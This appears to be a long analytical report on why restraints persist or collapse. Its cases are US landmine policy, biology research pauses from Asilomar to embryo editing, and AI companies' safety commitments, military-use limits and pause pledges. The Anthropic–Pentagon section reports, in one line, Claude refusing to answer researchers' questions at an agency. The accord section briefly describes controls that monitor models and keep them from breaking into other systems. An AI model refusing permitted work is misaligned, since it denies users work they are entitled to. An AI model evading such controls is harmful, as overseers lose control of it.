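An anti-personnel landmine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. The United States never joined. Bill Clinton set 2006 as a target for joining if the Pentagon could find alternatives by then, but George W. Bush abandoned that goal in 2004.

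In 2014 Barack Obama banned American forces from using anti-personnel mines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula, where the Pentagon counted on them to slow an invasion from the North, and ordered the destruction of those not needed there. Trump left the ban in place for the first three years of his term. The Department of Defense finished a study in 2018 and issued a new policy in January 2020, which allowed commanders to use mines "in exceptional circumstances" if they were non-persistent, meaning that they destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The White House said that Obama's limits put troops at risk, Good Morning America reported. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objected that the country had last produced mines in 1997 and that nobody could be sure how many of the ageing devices would fail to switch themselves off.

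Biden restored the ban outside Korea in June 2022. On 20 November 2024 his Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained why the administration would nevertheless send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. He said Russia now led its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles, and the Ukrainians needed something to slow them down (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Cites Changing Russian Tactics as Reason for Reversing Landmine Policy*, 2024). Officials called the decision a "limited exception", and *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) describes it as a change to the administration's own policy against such transfers.

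The same president who set the rule made the exception for Ukraine two years later, so the decision did not reflect a new leader's views. Ukraine, an ally, was losing ground, and the rule limited how he could help it.

The next reversal did come from a change of government. On 2 December 2025 Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in a memorandum from the Department of War (2025) that the president had rescinded Biden's policy. He ordered a new policy within 90 days and put interim rules into effect immediately. Commanders may again approve the use of mines, with no geographic limits. The armed forces may destroy only mines that are unsafe or no longer work, which reverses Obama's instruction to dispose of surplus stocks. Hegseth cited an unusually dangerous world and the possibility of facing larger enemy forces.

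American policy on using these mines thus changed in 2014, 2020, 2022 and 2025, each time by a president's decision and each time in the direction his party favoured. Some limits survived every change:

- American forces may not use persistent mines. George W. Bush set that rule in 2004, with effect from the end of 2010, and Hegseth kept it.
- Mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. This is in some respects stricter than the treaty that the United States has joined, the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996.
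- American forces must follow that protocol, which requires them to record minefields, protect civilians and deal with the mines after the fighting.

Only the last of these is backed by a treaty. A president could drop the other two by memorandum, but the Pentagon has little use for persistent mines, which can also kill its own soldiers as they advance. The part of the policy that changed between administrations restricted mines that commanders wanted to use again.

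The reversals also changed policy more than practice. American forces have laid almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, regardless of the policy in force. The clearest change in practice was the shipment of mines to Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it is unclear whether Trump has continued those transfers.

### The export moratorium of 1992

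Congress had banned exports of anti-personnel mines much earlier, in October 1992, at the urging of Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans. The ban was for one year, and in 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it by three more. Congress extended it again under Clinton and George W. Bush, and the extension it passed in December 2007 ran until October 2014.

The moratorium lasted 22 years on those terms, through three changes of party in the White House, while the rules on use were less settled. Its legal force since then is less clear. Biden's officials presented the Ukrainian shipments as an exception to presidential policy, which suggests they did not think a statute barred them. Under Hegseth's interim rules, his department will not seek to transfer mines "except as provided for under U.S. law", which leaves the limits on exports to Congress.

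### Legal form and cost

The export moratorium lasted while the ban on use came and went, partly because Congress had written the moratorium into law and presidents set the ban by memorandum. A president who wanted to sell mines before 2014 would have needed Congress to change the law or let it lapse, whereas Trump could cancel Biden's policy without a vote.

But the export restraint was also less of a burden than the ban on use. Mine exports earned American companies little, and the armed forces did not depend on them. The Senate voted 100 to 0 to restrict them, so it was not holding back a president who badly wanted to export mines. The ban on use took away a weapon that commanders said they might need in a war. When a transfer finally seemed militarily useful, in 2024, the export restraint gave way within one presidency, though by then it apparently rested on policy alone. Comparing mine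 exports with mine use therefore cannot separate the effect of law from the effect of how burdensome each restraint was.

The anti-satellite cases help test whether legal form determines if a restraint lasts, because the restraint that gave up little was a policy and the one that gave up more was a law. Harris's anti-satellite pledge is as weak in form as Biden's landmine policy, and Trump, a hostile successor, inherited both. His government revoked the landmine policy but left the pledge alone, so form cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the Pentagon wanted landmines but did not want to shoot down any satellites.

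The 1985 bar is the best evidence that a law can change what a government does. Reagan wanted to test, and the Air Force had a missile that had just worked, but the bar held until they gave the missile up. A presidential pledge would not have prevented the tests, because Reagan himself wanted them. But the bar applied only while the Soviet Union refrained from testing, which it did. Nobody knows whether Congress would have kept the bar for long after a Soviet test, and the missile's rising cost would have been an argument against the missile even without the bar.

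Even a binding treaty that has held for years can fail when its members expect to need the weapons it bans. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. Ukraine, already at war, tried to suspend its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that and the other members rejected the move.

What a government gives up by keeping a restraint thus seems to decide whether anyone tries to end it, and the restraint's legal form seems to decide how hard it is to succeed. If so, the satellite pledge is safe while American generals do not want to break it, but has almost no protection if they change their minds. Congress could add some now and give up little by doing so. Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions in December 2022 supporting the UN vote, but these lapsed within weeks,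 and the Lowy Institute's commentary found no later bill to make the pledge binding. The commentary considers whether the Pentagon opposes a law, Congress has forgotten about it, or the White House prefers a promise it can drop. It finds that the record fits the last two explanations equally well.

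## Research pauses by biologists, from 1974 to today

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment that several laboratories were planning. They had no authority over other laboratories. A president who gives up weapons tests can order the armed forces not to carry them out, but scientists who want a pause have to persuade their competitors or get research funders to insist on it.

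### The recombinant DNA pause

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his group planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A microbiologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, and issued the rules that followed the pause.

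By 1973 a newly isolated enzyme let researchers cut DNA and splice together pieces from very different sources. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In a letter to the journal Science, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

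- Type 1 was making new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass on, if these might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have.
- Type 2 was joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

Researchers who wanted to put animal DNA into bacteria had only to weigh their plans carefully. Berg's group conceded that nobody had demonstrated the potential danger. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. An international meeting early in 1975 would discuss what to do next. The group also asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

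Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, claimed that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he had organised the moratorium and nobody was inspecting laboratories. But Fredrickson also describes many complaints and no breaches. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped Type 1 experiments already under way and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson, who had worked on plasmids for years, wrote to Nature that he wished the Americans had been less pompous. Nature had dropped a word from its version of the Americans' letter proposing the moratorium, which made it look as though they wanted to ban his research.

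Competition for commercial rights continued during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on basic gene-splicing methods, naming Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as inventors. Both had signed the July letter, but they had done the work before the pause, so they broke no promise. Still, Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows how awkward it was for Stanford to seek ownership of a technique while its scientists were telling others to go slow. Two of the inventors' co-authors refused to sign away their claims. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity might ruin the talks on safety.

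### What Asilomar decided

About 150 scientists, some 60 from outside the United States, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the moratorium without adopting the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how a court might hold scientists liable for an accident and warned that public bodies would insist on a say. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something before they left.

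Berg's committee wrote a draft statement overnight and handed it out on the last morning. Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, suggested testing opinion on one sentence from it: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. When Berg later called a vote on the whole statement, four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen.

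In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that precautions should match the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria and viruses that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The scientists lifted most of the pause but kept it for some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of a culture that might make something harmful.

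The day after the Asilomar conference, a new NIH committee adopted its provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976, NIH replaced these rules with guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The guidelines did not bind anyone whose research NIH did not support (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

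The full pause lasted just over seven months. Scientists who kept to it lost some time but could expect a decision soon, because the organisers had announced the meeting at the outset. The field was small enough for most of its leading figures to meet in one chapel and argue face to face. NIH was the main funder of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and also gave grants to some European laboratories. NIH did not enforce the pause, but anyone who broke it would presumably have had to ask the agency for money later.

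Competition caused more trouble once the rules were in place. In early 1977, a University of California, San Francisco researcher trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified. Yi reports that the researcher's colleagues kept working with the results for some weeks after discovering the breach, then destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the same university found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

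Unlike the 1974 pause, the NIH rules had no end date that a company could wait for, and the first company to make insulin stood to earn a fortune. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, found a lawful way around the rules. The strictest ones covered natural DNA from animals and viruses, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, and by September 1978 it had made human insulin in bacteria. NIH began relaxing the rules late that year.

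### Whether the agenda was too narrow

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha object more broadly that the organisers considered only the risk they understood best, an accidental escape from a laboratory, and let the people with most to gain from permissive rules write them. David Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss military uses or altering human genes. The meeting also did not consider releasing modified organisms on purpose, and *CRISPR Democracy* interprets the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening what the scientists had left out. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, adds that self-regulation protected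 scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually bred distrust.

Berg gave some evidence for this view. *Trust in Science*, a later comparison with gene editing, quotes him admitting that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

Berg replied that the other questions were still far off in 1975, while laboratories were already planning the experiments whose safety was in doubt. He also thought the scientists earned public trust by raising the alarm themselves, against their own interest. He wrote that nobody had documented any harm to public health after hundreds of millions of experiments. That record suggests the experiments were safe, but it doesn't settle who should have decided whether to run them. NIH partly conceded the point by consulting specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment before it issued the 1976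 guidelines.

The narrow agenda probably helped the pause end in an agreement, because it dealt with questions scientists can test, such as whether a weakened bacterium survives outside the laboratory. They could not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in a few days, and if they had made that a condition for resuming, some laboratories might well have stopped waiting.

### The bird-flu pause of 2012–13

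In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu viruses spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. An American advisory board at first recommended that journals leave out the details of the experiments.

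On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and to let governments and others discuss the risks. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February called for a longer pause, and the researchers extended it without setting a new end date.

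Influenza researchers ended their moratorium on H5N1 transmission studies on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. The forty scientists who signed the announcement argued that the pause had served its purpose in many countries and that the work was urgent because the virus might evolve to spread between mammals in nature. Laboratories could restart in countries whose governments had decided on the conditions for the research. Those in the United States, or with American funding, were to wait for the US government to set its conditions, which it did the following month.

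The pause promised in the journal lasted six times as long as planned, with no reported breach. The leaders of the two main competing groups had both signed the promise, so neither expected to lose ground to the other. Both also had NIH funding and were unlikely to get more by defying the agency while it was writing new conditions. But the signatories decided when to end the pause, and critics who thought nobody should do this research had not changed their minds.

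### From a funding pause to a review

The next pause came from a funder, the American government. In the summer of 2014 one of its laboratories may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, another sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. On 17 October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research. The administration also asked researchers already doing it, with or without federal money, to pause voluntarily.

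NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some researchers had protested that the pause covered work meant to produce vaccines or animal models of disease. The exemptions made the pause easier to keep but left a lot to the agency's judgement. In 2016 NIH decided that experiments with bat coronaviruses by the American group EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan fell outside the pause. Critics have disputed that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic began.

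Obama's science office published guidance on 9 January 2017, eleven days before Donald Trump took office. A department could end the pause for its own research by adopting a review process that met the guidance. Trump's health department did so on 19 December 2017. From then on, a panel of officials had to assess certain experiments before the department funded them. The pause had lasted three years and two months, including eleven months under a president from the other party.

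That was only a modest test of whether a pause can survive a change of government, because Trump had no known wish to restart the experiments quickly and inherited a procedure for ending the pause that his officials only had to complete. The review replaced the general pause with case-by-case permission, and in 2018 the department cleared new flu work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

Trump's second administration tightened restrictions instead. Joe Biden's science office had written a broader review policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed an order telling officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until they had done so. The order also ended federal support for such work in China, Iran and other countries that the government considered a concern or thought had too little oversight. Its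 definition covered germs and toxins in general, far more than the three viruses covered by the 2014 pause. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

NIH acted quickly on the suspension, telling grantees to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025. Nature reported that summer that the agency had suspended dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis. The replacement policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in early September without one. Researchers therefore knew what would end the pause but not when. This time a new president had made a restraint stricter, partly because he and many of his supporters believed that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

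### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a method developed in 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to edit human embryos. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore called for restraint. Issues in Science and Technology describes their call as a proposed worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the genome.

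An international summit in Washington that December was less definite. Its organisers, chaired by Baltimore, said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society that the particular use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue. They set no end date and did not say who would decide whether society agreed. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict conditions, although nobody had shown that such a consensus existed.

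In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, and he claimed that the ethical guidance of the time supported him. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The conditions that had helped the 1974 pause were all absent. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, no single funder controlled them, and ambitious scientists had no date by which they could expect permission.

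In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, asked governments for a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, during which no country would allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. After that, each country could approve particular uses if it gave public notice and consulted others first. Baltimore did not sign. No worldwide moratorium followed, though the organisers of a third summit, in London in 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

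In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat patients by editing cells that are not passed on to children, so they could lose public support if someone else's edited baby were harmed. The same year two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing against inherited disease. Preventive raised about $30 million and promised not to attempt a pregnancy unless research showed the method was safe. Berg had warned in 2004 that an Asilomar-style meeting would fail on disputes mixed up with "economic self-interest" and religious conflict.

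In the United States, a funding condition restrains these companies more than any scientists' statement does. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from spending money to review applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which in practice rules out a lawful trial. Congress must renew the ban every year. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The ban does not apply abroad, where a company with enough money could look for a more permissive government.

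## AI companies' promises to governments and on military use

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to Joe Biden's White House about the safety of their models. Eighteen months later Donald Trump took over from Biden. Trump could reverse Biden's orders, but the companies had made these promises themselves, so he could only decide whether to hold the companies to them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

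The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft. They promised to share information about risks with governments and competitors, report what their models could and could not do, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

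None of the companies promised to stop developing or releasing anything, and a company that ignored the commitments faced no penalty. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

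The revocation did not cancel the companies' promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). It probably prolonged them formally, because the regulations meant to replace them were now further off.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the companies had kept their eight commitments. They broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator described.

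The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3. The first seven companies averaged 69 per cent and the September group 44.6. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 in its results section, but the lower figure fits the individual scores in the paper.

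A low score may only mean that a company kept its promise without saying so publicly. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A high score may reflect something a company would have done anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. Fourteen got full marks for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. The evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show whether the companies did less to keep their promises after Biden's officials left.

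### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise to the British and South Korean governments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government stressed that the group included Chinese and Emirati companies as well as American ones.

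The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold.

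This was a conditional moratorium, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as long as they publicly explained why. A company whose model came close to a threshold could therefore stop work on it or raise the threshold and explain the change.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by about a month after the deadline. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices such as phones. In December 2025 METR still listed the same four companies as having published nothing. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also judged the frameworks' contents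 and concluded that most of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

Both host countries changed governments. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and South Korea's parliament impeached its president that December, which led to an election in June 2025. Neither change seems to have made much difference. The new UK government kept the commitments on its website and added signatories three days before the Paris summit. The four companies that published nothing were all based outside Britain and South Korea.

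The choice of the next host probably mattered more. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, criticises the French organisers of the Paris summit for leaving out any follow-up on the frameworks that companies had promised to publish in time for it. Companies that missed the deadline therefore did not have to explain why to the governments that had obtained the promise.

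The companies that published frameworks could still weaken them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. The institute gave its best grade, a C+, to Anthropic.

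### Google and OpenAI loosen their limits on military work

Some companies also limited what armed forces could do with their technology. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

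Google dropped both limits on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, justified the decision by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles could not replace binding law.

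The pledge lasted more than six years. Pichai led Google both when it made the pledge and when it dropped it, so a change of leadership at the company cannot explain the decision. Google dropped the pledge two weeks after Trump took office, and the change of government may have made that decision easier. But the company gave competition as its reason, and it had already won a share of a large Pentagon cloud computing contract in 2022, under Biden.

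OpenAI had loosened its rules a year earlier. Its usage policy had banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. In January 2024 it removed the general ban on military use but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or injure people. OpenAI said the old wording left unclear whether it allowed useful national security work, such as a project on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Critics told the Intercept, the news site that first reported the change, that the new wording was vague and raised doubts about how OpenAI would enforce it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones.

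### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had accepted military work. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the company says it was the first to put frontier models on classified American government networks, in June 2024. In July 2025 it was one of four American companies to sign Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked for two exceptions.

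Anthropic did not want Claude to control fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable and thought they would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, which it said violated their fundamental rights. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons but not the one to surveillance.

On 27 February 2026, after the talks had failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March under two separate laws, which let him also keep Anthropic's products out of military contractors' work. In June the Commerce Department reportedly restricted exports of two Anthropic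 models, but lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC in November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the department's suppliers develop weapons, so a company that forbids them to use its software for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out all weapons development and battlefield management, which is a much broader set of restrictions than Anthropic described. The Pentagon had still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

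Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI noted in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

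On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law does not require bad intent by the supplier, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and decided that it was, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude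 after delivery.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that companies could not keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a supply risk designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

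On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stands unless the full court reverses this ruling too.

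The Trump administration had itself signed the contract in July 2025, so a change of government did not cause this dispute. The pressure came from a customer that could choose other suppliers and also had the legal powers of a state. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Even if Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could still ask a competitor.

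Anthropic has kept its two limits so far, and it had the financial strength to do so. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, although some contractors became more cautious. The company went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to keep such limits.

### The White House accord of September 2026

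Four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a safety agreement with Trump. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four kinds of check:

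- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

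The accord has no legal force. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe how they test the models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and the companies say they are committed to the checks whether or not a law requires them (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The companies did not promise to pause anything, and those that paused training in 2026 made their own separate decisions to do so.

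Twenty months after revoking Biden's order, Trump obtained the same kind of voluntary promise that Biden had. All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Trump's version is better in one respect, because it specifies who should check each company's work. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the four checks do not include publishing their findings. Wang and colleagues had identified the lack of public verification as a central flaw of the 2023 commitments.

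On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX representing xAI, to set dates. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. Outsiders will find it harder to learn what an auditor was allowed to examine than to confirm that a company has hired one.

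### What the new Congress could change

The members elected to Congress in November 2026 take their seats in January 2027. Lotz wrote in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are building. These restrictions are still proposals, and Congress has not made the accord or the Seoul commitments binding.

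Two of the companies published their own proposals on 30 November. Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas. States have led AI regulation so far, but some politicians in Washington want a federal law to override state laws. A weak federal law that did so could leave the companies with fewer legal duties than they have now.

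Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Congress therefore has a better chance of imposing a restriction by attaching it to a spending or defence act that he wants to sign, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1992. Such an act could limit autonomous weapons, for example, or narrow the power that Hegseth used against Anthropic. A legal limit would apply to every company that supplies the Pentagon, so a company that refused the restricted work would no longer lose it to a competitor.

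## AI companies' pause pledges and actual pauses, 2023–2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

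None of the leading laboratories announced such a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May Google said that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Because the signatories had asked for a joint pause, each company could wait for the others to stop first, and nobody had the authority to make them all pause.

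Dario Amodei of Anthropic still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asks what the laboratories would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but the signatories also wanted time for regulators, auditing and liability rules, and governments could have worked on those without better models.

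### Anthropic's pledge of 2023 and its revision

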